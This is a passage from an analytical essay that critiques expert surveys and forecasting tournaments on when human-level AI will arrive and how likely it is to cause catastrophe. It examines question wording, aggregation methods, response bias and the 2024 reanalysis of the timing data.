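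The 2047 date is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, calls it a "median estimate", which is easy to misread as the middle respondent's answer. In the example above, two of the three respondents think HLMI will probably come after 2047. The early part of the curve is also easy to misread. The 2023 curve reaches 10% by 2027, but it would also do so if one respondent in ten were certain of HLMI by then and the other nine gave it no chance.

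A gamma curve also rises towards 100% however late a person's dates are, so the method treats every respondent as sure that HLMI will come eventually. This has little effect on a combined forecast for 2047, but for a date several centuries away the product approaches the full 9%, even if many respondents doubt that HLMI is possible.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
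| Year of 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year of 50% chance of FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the 14 months before the 2023 survey, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The margin of error around the 2023 curve is narrower than in 2022 only because more people answered. This margin measures how precisely the survey estimated the average view, and individual forecasts were still very far apart.

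### Why the answers for tasks and jobs differ

In all three rounds, the 50% date for FAOL was more than sixty years after the one for HLMI. This is hard to make sense of. An occupation is either a complex task or a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. FAOL should therefore be at least as likely as HLMI by any given date, but respondents' combined forecasts give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL only a 20% chance by around 2051.

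Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they mention two differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. Suppose FAOL respondents allowed for such a disruption and thought it would rule out full automation by 2047. They would have to put the chance of a disruption at 60% to lower the chance of full automation by that year from 50% to 20%.

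The preceding questions may matter more. People in the FAOL group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and gave dates for that too. Someone who has just given a very late date for one job can hardly give an earlier date for all jobs. The HLMI group did not get these questions. The questions may have led the FAOL group to think harder about the difficult cases, or to focus on one extreme example. The phrase "full automation of labor" may also have made people think of machines taking over the jobs, although the question was only about feasibility.

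A third method gives dates closer to the HLMI answers. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the progress needed to reach human level in their own area had happened since they started working in it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. However, each projection covers only one area of AI, and reaching human level in every area would take at least as long as in the slowest one.

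### Asking for years or for probabilities

The wording of the timing question also has a large effect. In 2023, people asked for the year by which HLMI would have a given probability put a 50% chance at 2040, 17 years away, while people asked for the probability of HLMI by a given year put it at 2057, 34 years away. The second wording also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022.

Grace and colleagues combined both halves in the pooled curve to arrive at 2047. This is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows which wording better captures people's real expectations, but few respondents may hold the resulting view. The 17-year gap between the wordings is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That shift is still real, since both surveys used both wordings, and even the later 2023 date is earlier than the 2060 estimate from 2022.

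### What respondents expected from HLMI

In 2023, 2,704 people answered the outcome question, and 68% of them thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave it at least 10%. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely, 48% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

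Overall, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. The other 36% gave 0% to at least one of them. The geometric mean of odds does not work with zeros, so an analyst using it has to replace them with some small number, and the result depends heavily on the number chosen.

The table compares the 2016 and 2023 answers with those from a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues. They contacted 2,652 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and 524 responded.

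| Long-run outcome | 2016 median | Zhang and colleagues, 2019 median | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| Total | 80% | 75% | 75% | 100% |

Every respondent's answers had to add up to 100%, so the means do too, but the medians add up to much less because respondents disagree about where most of the probability belongs. Suppose there are three outcomes and three respondents, each of whom puts 80% on a different outcome and 10% on each of the other two. The median for every outcome is 10%, so the medians add up to 30%.

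The medians therefore cannot serve as one probability distribution. The 2023 medians add up to 75%, so reading them as a typical researcher's forecast leaves 25% of the probability unassigned. Dividing each median by 0.75, as Bostrom did in his book with the earlier survey, makes the total 100% but gives the extreme outcomes less probability than the means do. An extremely good outcome gets 13%, compared with a mean of 23%, and an extremely bad one gets 7%, compared with 9%.

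The median can also stay the same when opinions change. The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

The lower figure of 2% from 2019 is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues found a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, almost the same date as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. But *2022 expert survey on progress in ai*, AI Impacts' account of its second round, notes that Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, so much of their data is not directly comparable. Because the answers depend so much on wording, the difference between 2% and 5% may not reflect a change of mind.

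### Three questions about extinction

The phrase "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" could also cover other disasters, so the survey also asked about extinction more directly. Each respondent got one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause and period | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
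|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances might cause extinction, so extinction from that cause cannot be more likely than extinction from all of them together. Yet both the median and the mean are higher for loss of control. The two questions went to different random groups from the same population, so no individual contradicted themselves, but one consistent person could not give both groups' answers. Perhaps naming a specific cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

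Respondents were not asked to assume that HLMI will exist in any of these questions, so their answers already allow for the possibility that AI never becomes powerful enough to do such harm. Multiplying 16.2% by the 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 would therefore discount for that possibility twice.

The question with the 100-year limit is the survey's closest to a direct question about the combined forecast, because AI can cause extinction by 2123 only if a sufficiently powerful system arrives and does the damage by then. The mean answer was 14.4%, which is higher than anything an analyst could get by multiplying the timing and outcome answers. Each respondent's product can't exceed the probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome if HLMI exists, and the mean of those probabilities is only 9%.

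The mismatch has several possible explanations. AI might cause a catastrophe without being able to do every task better than people. Some respondents may regard permanent disempowerment as merely "bad on balance". People may also give a higher number when considering one event alone than when dividing 100% among five outcomes. The survey does not separate these explanations, but the comparison suggests that multiplying survey answers could produce a figure well below the one respondents would give if asked directly.

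### Multiplying the answers

For HLMI by 2047 followed by an extremely bad outcome, the calculation is 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045, or 4.5%. Other answers from the same survey give quite different results:

| Chance of arrival | Chance of outcome | Product |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI by 2047: 50% | Extremely bad, mean: 9% | 4.5% |
| HLMI by 2047: 50% | Extremely bad, median: 5% | 2.5% |
| HLMI by 2047: 50% | Bad or extremely bad, means: 27% | 13.5% |
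| HLMI by 2027: 10% | Extremely bad, mean: 9% | 0.9% |
| FAOL by 2051: 20% | Extremely bad, mean: 9% | 1.8% |

The last row takes its outcome share from a question about HLMI, so it makes sense only if HLMI and FAOL are the same event. In that case, the survey gives two incompatible probabilities for that event, and the choice between them matters more than any correction to the arithmetic. The fixed-years effect adds to the problem, because the 4.5% applies to 2040 if we use only the fixed-probabilities answers, but to 2057 if we use only the fixed-years answers.

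The outcome question asks about effects "in the long run", so 4.5%, like Müller and Bostrom's figures, is not the chance of a catastrophe by the stated date. Someone who expects HLMI in 2040 and a disaster in 2300 contributes as much to the 9% as someone who expects both in 2040. The timing question is also about what machines could do, and people may not use them that way until later. Only the extinction question with the 100-year limit puts a date on the harm.

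The 4.5% also comes from multiplying the group's averages rather than each person's own answers, which may make it too low. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI earlier than others and also gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. If the same pattern holds among individuals, people who think HLMI likely by 2047 also tend to give these outcomes higher probabilities, and multiplying each person's own answers before averaging would give more than 4.5%.

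The corresponding product from Müller and Bostrom's survey is 9% (50% × 18%, for HLMI by 2040). Most of the difference probably comes from who took part. The most-cited AI researchers in their sample put 8% on an extremely bad outcome, close to the 9% in the AI Impacts survey. Among mainstream AI researchers, the two surveys therefore agree fairly well about the outcome, despite defining HLMI differently.

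Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, while the mean chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. Multiplying each mean by 50% gives a 7% chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI arriving by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and 4.5% by 2047 in the 2023 survey. A fair comparison needs the same date for both. The chance for 2047 rose only if the 2022 survey gave HLMI less than about a 32% chance of arriving by then, since 0.32 × 14% is also about 4.5%. News reports that mentioned only the earlier dates could easily have given readers the impression that researchers had become more alarmed.

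### Who did not answer

The most common criticism of the surveys is that only 15% of the people contacted took part, and that people worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. AI Impacts replies that this rate is normal for a survey of this size. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a rate of 4%. By these comparisons, the response rate was not unusually low, but a normal rate can still produce a biased sample.

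The invitation is better evidence. It described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, and they could see at most three pages of questions, only the third of which mentioned extinction. Most people who didn't take part therefore didn't know that the survey would ask about extinction, although some may have recognised the organisers or followed the links to earlier rounds.

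AI Impacts also separately analyzed respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and who are therefore unlikely to have taken part because they were worried about AI risk. Their median for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is strong evidence against selection bias in the median, but weaker evidence against it in the combined forecast, which uses the mean and so is more sensitive to a small group of very worried people.

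Any such effect would be modest. About 10% of respondents said they had a particular interest in the subject, and people who had thought more about it gave somewhat higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. If that tenth of the sample averaged 25%, for instance, the rest would average about 7%, and leaving the group out would lower the combined forecast from 4.5% to 3.6%.

People who found the questions about extinction silly may also have quit partway through, which would bias the mean upward. This could have had little effect in 2023, when 95% of respondents finished. Even if the 74 people who did not answer the outcome question had all put 0% on an extremely bad outcome, the mean would fall only from 9% to 8.8%. The possible effect is larger for 2022, when 27% of respondents did not finish and only 559 of 738 answered the outcome question. Counting all the missing answers as 0% would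 lower that year's mean from 14% to 10.6%. Drop-outs could therefore explain much, but not all, of the apparent decline in worry between 2022 and 2023.

Some of the biases that AI Impacts measured suggest that the combined forecast should be higher. People who had studied in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, and they expected HLMI earlier and gave higher probabilities of extinction. Women were 66% as likely to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people contacted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that surveys of this kind may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, which would make the dates too early and could make the predicted outcomes too favourable.

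The survey cannot measure the opinions of people who refuse on principle to take part, as Hubert Dreyfus did in 2012. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined a quick way to explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Twelve responses are far too few to estimate how common such refusals are.

### Experts in AI, but not in forecasting

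The respondents know how AI works, but they have no record of predicting its progress or its effects on society. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online summary of the results, found it hard to believe that such a broad group were all experts. Another replied that "expert" referred to the respondents' machine learning research and did not imply expertise about risk.

Limiting the sample to more senior researchers would not change the outcome forecast much. According to AI Impacts, 56% of respondents with more than 10,000 citations gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was 48% among people who had spent more than 20 years in their current field. But neither citations nor experience shows that someone is good at forecasting.

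Grace and colleagues largely accept the criticism. They point out that experts have often forecast poorly in their own fields, and that the answers vary so much that only a few can be close to the truth. They think the averages may still be informative, since the errors in many noisy guesses can cancel out. But errors cancel only if people make different ones. If a question's wording pushes everyone in the same direction, as the FAOL and fixed-years results suggest, adding respondents does not correct the error. The 2023 survey had almost four times as many respondents as the 2022 survey, and the gap between HLMI and FAOL was still 69 years.

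AI Impacts adds that policymakers have to rely on someone's guesses, because a decision to speed up or regulate AI implies a view of the future. The survey also showed that some people in the field, not only outsiders, worry about extinction, which is useful to know even if the numbers are unreliable. These are good reasons to run the surveys but weaker reasons to multiply their results, since a product such as 4.5% is useful only if its inputs are roughly right.

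A more technical objection is that people unused to small probabilities may write 5% when they mean something much smaller. In one experiment, members of the public gave far lower estimates of extinction risk after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. AI Impacts replies that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would naturally enter 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that the many respondents who gave 10% or more are very unlikely to have meant a tiny probability. Some answers of 0% or 1% may well stand for much smaller or slightly larger probabilities, but this makes almost no difference to the mean or the median. It would matter a great deal for the geometric mean of odds, where changing an answer from 1% to one in a million has about as much effect as changing one from 99% to 1%.

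## The 2024 reanalysis of the AI Impacts timing data

In December 2024 AI Impacts published a second analysis of the timing answers from its 2023 survey. Adamczewski wrote new software to process the answers and got a 50% date of 2073 for the automation of all tasks or jobs, 26 years later than the 2047 that Grace and colleagues reported for HLMI. According to AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the report improves on the earlier analysis in several ways, and anyone can use the code to try other variations.

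Three changes affect the pooled curve. Adamczewski merged the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, pooled them with the median instead of the mean, and replaced the gamma distribution with more flexible curves.

| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski, HLMI and FAOL merged | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| Earlier method, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Earlier method, FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

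The published paper puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2116, not 2110. Adamczewski does not explain the difference. It amounts to at most three percentage points of probability, because the FAOL curve rises by about half a point a year before 2110 and much more slowly afterwards.

For HLMI, the new curve reaches 20% probability 17 years later than the old one, but it reaches 80% seven years earlier. Merging alone could not have produced the earlier 80% date, because both old curves stay below 80% until 2110, and so does any average of them. The change must come mainly from using the median, since the choice of fitted curve makes hardly any difference.

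### Mean or median

The first decision was whether to pool the probabilities at each year or the years at each probability. Averaging years was unworkable with these data because some people answered "never". Among people who gave years for FAOL, the median answer for a 50% chance was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000. The method can work well on subjects where "never" is not a possible answer. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* compared the two methods using professional forecasts of GDP growth and inflation, and averaging the values at each probability gave better results.

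The median gives the same curve in either direction, which left a choice between the median and the mean of probabilities. The two differ even before anyone fits a curve, as the answers to the fixed-years wording show:

| Time from the survey | HLMI, mean | HLMI, median | FAOL, mean | FAOL, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18% | 10% | 6% | 0% |
| 20 years | 35% | 30% | 12% | 2% |
| 40 years | 55% | 50% | not asked | not asked |
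| 50 years | not asked | not asked | 25% | 10% |

The means are higher because most people gave low probabilities and a minority gave high ones. For dates far enough in the future, most people gave high probabilities and a minority gave low ones, so the medians are higher. Suppose five people give 0%, 0%, 5%, 40% and 80% for 2050, and 10%, 60%, 95%, 100% and 100% for 2150. The mean rises from 25% to 73%, while the median rises from 5% to 95%. Adamczewski found the same crossover for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations in the survey. A median curve therefore starts lower and ends higher than a mean curve, which makes the forecast look more certain.

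This also explains the strange date of 2843. If a fifth of respondents gave full automation almost no chance for several centuries, the mean probability could not pass 80% until their estimates began to rise, even if everyone else was certain.

*Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* argues that the median is better calibrated than the mean if experts are independent and well calibrated, meaning that things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. AI researchers are unlikely to meet either condition. They read the same papers and follow the same product launches, and their answers to different wordings of the timing question cannot all be well calibrated.

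The mean has a practical advantage over the median in a combined forecast. The median chance of FAOL within ten years is 0%, so multiplying it by the survey's 9% average for an extremely bad outcome gives zero, even though at least 15% of respondents gave FAOL a chance of 10% or more within that time. Multiplying the mean chance of 6% by the same 9% gives about 0.5%, which is small but still relevant to anyone weighing a precaution.

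### Answers of 0% and 100%

Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of odds, but it does not work here because a single answer of 0% or 100% can override all the others. For nearly every year, many of the individual curves are at 0% or 100%, or so close that a computer rounds them to those values.

A computer can store a probability as small as 10⁻¹⁸, but one minus that number becomes exactly 1, so the computer rounds very high probabilities to 1 sooner than it rounds very low ones to 0. Better software could fix this rounding, but not the 0% and 100% answers that many respondents typed themselves. Among respondents who saw the fixed-years wording, at least half gave FAOL a 0% chance within 10 years, and at least 15% gave it a 0% chance within 50 years.

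Capping the answers, for example by changing everything below 1% to 1% and everything above 99% to 99%, avoids the problem, but the result then depends on the cap. Suppose nine people say 50% and one says 0%. The geometric mean of odds gives 44.5% with a cap at 10%, 38.7% with a cap at 1%, and 33.4% with a cap at 0.1%. Because the choice of cap is so subjective, Adamczewski did not use capping for the main result.

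When different caps were tried on the survey data, caps at about 10% and 90% brought the geometric mean of odds close to the ordinary mean, as they do in the example, where the mean is 45%. Using the mean is therefore roughly like refusing to believe any answer below 10% or above 90%. Adamczewski considers this extreme. Half the respondents had to give the years by which the chance would reach 10% and 90%, and it would be odd to ask for such probabilities and then distrust them.

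Some distrust seems reasonable, though. Granger Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, cites 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions in which people were persistently overconfident. Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has interviewed experts on climate and energy since the 1990s, tries to reduce the problem by challenging extreme answers. In one example, a colleague says the drive to the airport takes at most 45 minutes. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute drive and raises the maximum to 65. The AI Impacts respondents answered through an online form, and nobody asked them whether 0% meant no chance at all.

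### Fitting a curve to each person's answers

Pooling the raw answers would avoid curve fitting, but it only works within one version of one question. Some people gave years and others gave probabilities, and the two can't be averaged together. Even the two fixed-years questions don't match, because the longest period was 40 years for HLMI and 50 for FAOL, a difference that began as a mistake in an earlier survey.

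Some of the gamma curves are far from the respondent's answers. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve implies 99.98%. Adamczewski informally estimates that more than 15% of the curves fit extremely poorly.

Part of the problem is how Grace and colleagues measured error. They chose the curve with the smallest squared differences in probability, which treats a five-point miss as equally bad anywhere on the scale. But changing 50% to 45% is a modest revision, while changing 99% to 94% makes it six times as likely that the event will not happen. Adamczewski prefers log loss, which penalises misses near 0% and 100% more heavily. The new flexible curves pass through all three points exactly. Their mathematics is proprietary, but the fitted curves for this survey are public.

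None of this has much effect on the pooled forecast. Adamczewski found this somewhat surprising and suggests that most of the gamma curves were good enough. Averaging over many respondents probably explains much of the rest. If one person in a thousand moves from 90% to 99.98%, the mean rises by about 0.01 percentage points, and the median usually doesn't change because that person stays on the same side of it.

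### One headline or two

Merging the two questions has a much larger effect. For each question alone, the new method gives 50% dates very similar to the old ones, so nearly all of the shift from 2047 to 2073 comes from pooling the FAOL answers with the HLMI answers. Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight, so each FAOL answer counts about 2.2 times as much as an HLMI answer.

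The reanalysis mostly changes the date in the combined forecast. The 4.5% chance of an extremely bad outcome now applies to arrival by 2073 instead of 2047. The merged curve puts the chance of arrival by 2048 at 20%, and multiplying that by the 9% chance of an extremely bad outcome gives 1.8%.

The case for merging rests on how people use the results. Adamczewski argues that readers will remember one date whatever the authors do, and that offering two lets them pick the one that suits their preconceptions. Adamczewski checked this against the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

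Seven articles are a small sample, and a writer could innocently prefer HLMI because it comes first in the paper and has more than twice as many answers. But the preprint's abstract gives both 2047 and 2116, so the writers who left out 2116 had probably seen it. One of the six articles is about AI and real interest rates, where a difference of 69 years ought to matter.

The first of the two main objections to merging is that respondents may have understood the questions as being about different things. Based on testing questions in advance, Grace and colleagues think people may include physical work when they imagine automating occupations but not when they imagine automating tasks. If so, the merged curve mixes forecasts of two different events and has no clear meaning.

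The second objection is that the merged date may describe neither group. Suppose that, for some year, everyone in the HLMI group gives a probability between 40% and 90%, and everyone in the FAOL group gives one between 0% and 20%. With equal weights, the merged median falls between 20% and 40%, a range that nobody's answer fell in. Adamczewski concedes that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" when it depends so heavily on wording, but replies that Grace and colleagues had already merged the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. Anyone who objects to merging on principle should present those separately too, which would mean four curves.

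That is a fair reply, but the two mergers differ somewhat. Everyone who answered the HLMI question read the same definition, whichever wording they got, so they were at least trying to forecast the same event. We can't be as sure that the HLMI and FAOL questions are about the same event. If someone can report only one date, 2073 will probably mislead readers less than 2047. A combined forecast isn't limited to one date, so it seems better to do the calculation once for each question and show both results.

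A single headline date does not prevent selective reading either. Grilo (2025), in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, summarised the reanalysis for an online forum and offered a $10,000 bet to people who expect superintelligent AI soon. The title is accurate for readers who knew only the HLMI date, but wrong for those who knew only the FAOL date of 2116, because the merged date is 43 years earlier.

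Adamczewski advises against quoting a 50% date on its own. To summarize the results briefly, Adamczewski suggests saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103.

### Precision and disagreement

The original plots show a narrow band around the pooled curve. Grace and colleagues calculated it by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the respondents, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the curve for each. The band covers the middle 95% of the results.

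Such a band can be narrow even when respondents disagree widely. If individual probabilities for some year have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the average of the 1,714 HLMI answers has a standard error of 35/√1,714, or about 0.8 points, and the band extends about 1.7 points on either side.

Adamczewski replaced the band with the range of individual curves, and is more confident in this change than in any of the others. A range covering 95% of the curves would fill almost the whole plot, so the new one covers only the middle half. For 2048 it runs from 1% to 60%, so a quarter of respondents gave automation less than a 1% chance by then and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For 2103 it runs from 25% to 100%. Even if everyone agreed on a 9% chance of an extremely bad outcome, the middle half of the combined forecasts for 2048 would run from about 0.1% to 5.4%.

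A commenter on Grilo's summary noticed the 100% and wrote that people so certain about 2103 did not seem to be real experts. Grilo agreed that they were overconfident. This may be unfair to some of them, because nobody answered a question about 2103. Of the people who gave a probability for HLMI within 40 years, at most 15% went above 95%. Much of the apparent certainty about 2103 probably comes from extending people's curves decades past their last answer.

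Wording also widens the range of answers. About 85% of people who answered with years thought machines would have at least an even chance of doing a retail salesperson's job by 2043, compared with only about half of those who answered with probabilities. The two groups were random halves of the same population, so pooling them makes researchers look more divided than they would with a single wording.

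### Whether to average polarised answers

For FAOL, a large majority of respondents gave very low probabilities for 2040 and 2060, while a minority gave high ones. The answers for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. Most respondents were nearly certain that full automation will be feasible by 2500, but a sizeable minority were not. The HLMI answers are also skewed, but they never split as clearly into two groups.

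When opinion splits like this, an average may be a probability that hardly anyone holds. David Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, warned against treating the share of experts who hold a view as the probability that the view is correct. Taking the mean does this when opinion is polarised. If 60% of respondents are certain that machines will not be able to do every job by 2100, and 40% are certain that they will, the mean is 40%, which is just the share of respondents in the second group. It would be the right probability only if each respondent were equally likely to be correct, and a vote is weak evidence that they are.

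Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) discusses when to combine experts' judgments. In a talk based partly on that paper, Morgan, who has worked with Keith on several such studies, says it is generally better to display the range of judgments than to combine them. If experts rely on very different models of the science, the combined forecast may not represent anyone's judgment. Morgan also says that nobody should combine experts' distributions before putting them into a non-linear model, one whose output is not a weighted sum of its inputs. A forecast that combines timing and outcome is non-linear because it multiplies two uncertain quantities. Averaging each quantity across experts first loses any connection between when an expert expects advanced AI and how worried that expert is about it.

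One of the studies by Morgan's group asked ocean scientists how likely global warming was to shut down the Atlantic current that carries warm water north. In *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, Morgan uses the study to show that individual answers can give a very different impression from a consensus statement. The advice to the UN's climate panel was to record each author's own judgment before the authors began work on a joint one.

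These objections apply less directly to the AI surveys than to Morgan's interviews, which cover a small group of experts chosen to represent the main schools of thought. Those experts presumably disagree because they hold different theories. In the AI Impacts survey, the questionnaire may have helped create the two clusters of answers, near 0% and near 100%. Among people who gave probabilities for FAOL, half put the chance within 50 years at 10% or less. Among people who gave years, half expected a 90% chance within 100 years, and at least 15% expected that chance within 35 years. People who gave years are therefore probably overrepresented in the cluster near 100%, and people who gave probabilities in the cluster near 0%.

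Respondents were randomly assigned a wording, so some would presumably have landed in the other cluster if they had received the other version. Averaging answers that differ because of wording is easier to defend than averaging answers that reflect two theories of how AI will develop. Plotting the public data separately for each wording would show how much of the split remains.

The usual reply to Keith and Morgan is that a decision still requires a number. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, point out that people consult several experts to pool their knowledge and reduce error, and hold that policymaking commonly requires a single estimate. Morgan (2015), in *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple*, answers that decision-makers commonly want a single estimate because it makes their lives easier, but that they should not hide important disagreements behind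 a mathematical procedure.

The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. In a footnote, Bolger and Rowe accept that combining judgments may be inappropriate when the average does not properly represent any expert's views, or when the judgments are used in a very non-linear model. The two-peaked FAOL answers seem to fit the first case.

However, if no average is published, a funder still has to weigh the two clusters against each other. Morgan quotes the climate scientist Stephen Schneider, who made a similar point about emissions scenarios. Schneider urged the people who write them to attach probabilities, because otherwise policy analysts would have to work out implicit ones themselves.

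The funder may need much less than a precise probability. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and prevents $10 million of damage if machines can do every job by 2100, but is useless otherwise. It is worth buying if the chance of full automation by then is above 10%. People in the low cluster would refuse it and people in the high cluster would buy it, so the funder only has to judge whether the high cluster has more than about a 10% chance of being right. If people in both clusters would make the same choice, the funder wouldn't need to judge even that. With the 60–40 split above, a funder who used the mean of 40% would buy the precaution, and would still buy it if the mean were 20%, but a funder who used the median of 0% would not.

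## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Organisers can ask people for the combined forecast directly instead of joining separate answers about timing and outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants estimated the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe, or human extinction, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They did not have to assume that advanced AI would exist, so their estimates allowed for it arriving too late or not at all. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

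When forecasters are asked directly about the risk, analysts don't have to combine separate forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive and how it will turn out. They only have to choose how to pool the answers, without assuming how the risk depends on the arrival date. The date in the question also applies to the harm itself, not just to the arrival of the technology.

The drawback is that a single number doesn't show the reasons behind it. Suppose two people both put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1%. One thinks advanced AI has only a 2% chance of arriving by then, but a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does. The other is certain it will arrive and thinks it has a 1% chance of killing everyone. If a breakthrough made arrival by 2100 certain, the first person's estimate would rise to 50%, while the second person's would stay at 1%. People can give the same low estimate because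 they expect advanced AI to arrive late or because they expect it to be safe, and these beliefs call for different precautions.

### How the tournament worked

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction included any case in which AI left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, interviewed Karger, the institute's research director, who described four stages:

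1. Participants made their forecasts alone.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their answers.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, who debated and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made final changes.

Participants explained their reasoning throughout, and wrote more than five million words between them.

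Paying people for accuracy is difficult when the answer won't be known until 2100. The institute set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for short-range questions. For long-range questions, it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say and scored better the closer they came. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

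Reciprocal scoring has some experimental support. Karger's team had earlier divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups. One group earned nothing for accuracy, another earned more for being close to the truth, and a third earned more for predicting superforecasters' answers. The second and third groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the first. However, the answers to the questions in that experiment soon became known, and a group's opinion about 2100 may be a much worse guide to the truth. Karger also says the headline forecasts are mainly people's own beliefs, which they gave separately and without any such reward.

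### Who took part, and what they answered

In its full report, the institute counts 80 experts among the 169 participants, which leaves 89 superforecasters. Only 32 of the experts specialised in AI. The others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run threats in general. In a post on the AI risk results, written jointly with the institute, Hadshar evidently swaps the two numbers, giving 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, although the post's own table has answers from 88 superforecasters.

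| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The corresponding medians for extinction by 2100 from any cause were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. People sometimes quote these as the figures for AI, and Karger does so once in the interview.

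A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* calculated that the upper end of the 95% interval around the any-cause median was about twice the lower end for superforecasters and about three times for experts. Intervals of the same relative width around the AI medians would run from roughly 0.27% to 0.54% for superforecasters and from 1.7% to 5.2% for AI experts. The second interval should probably be wider, because there were only 29 AI experts. Even so, chance differences in who signed up are unlikely to explain the eightfold gap between the medians. Another commenter pointed out that these intervals describe uncertainty about the group's median, not how unsure each forecaster was.

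In both groups the mean is probably well above the median, as it was in the AI Impacts survey, so anyone who wants to use the tournament's forecasts to calculate expected harm would need the individual answers.

Neither group was a random sample. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample of people willing to spend months on the project. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI risk is common. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they did not think the risks were real, so those who did may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

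### What months of argument changed

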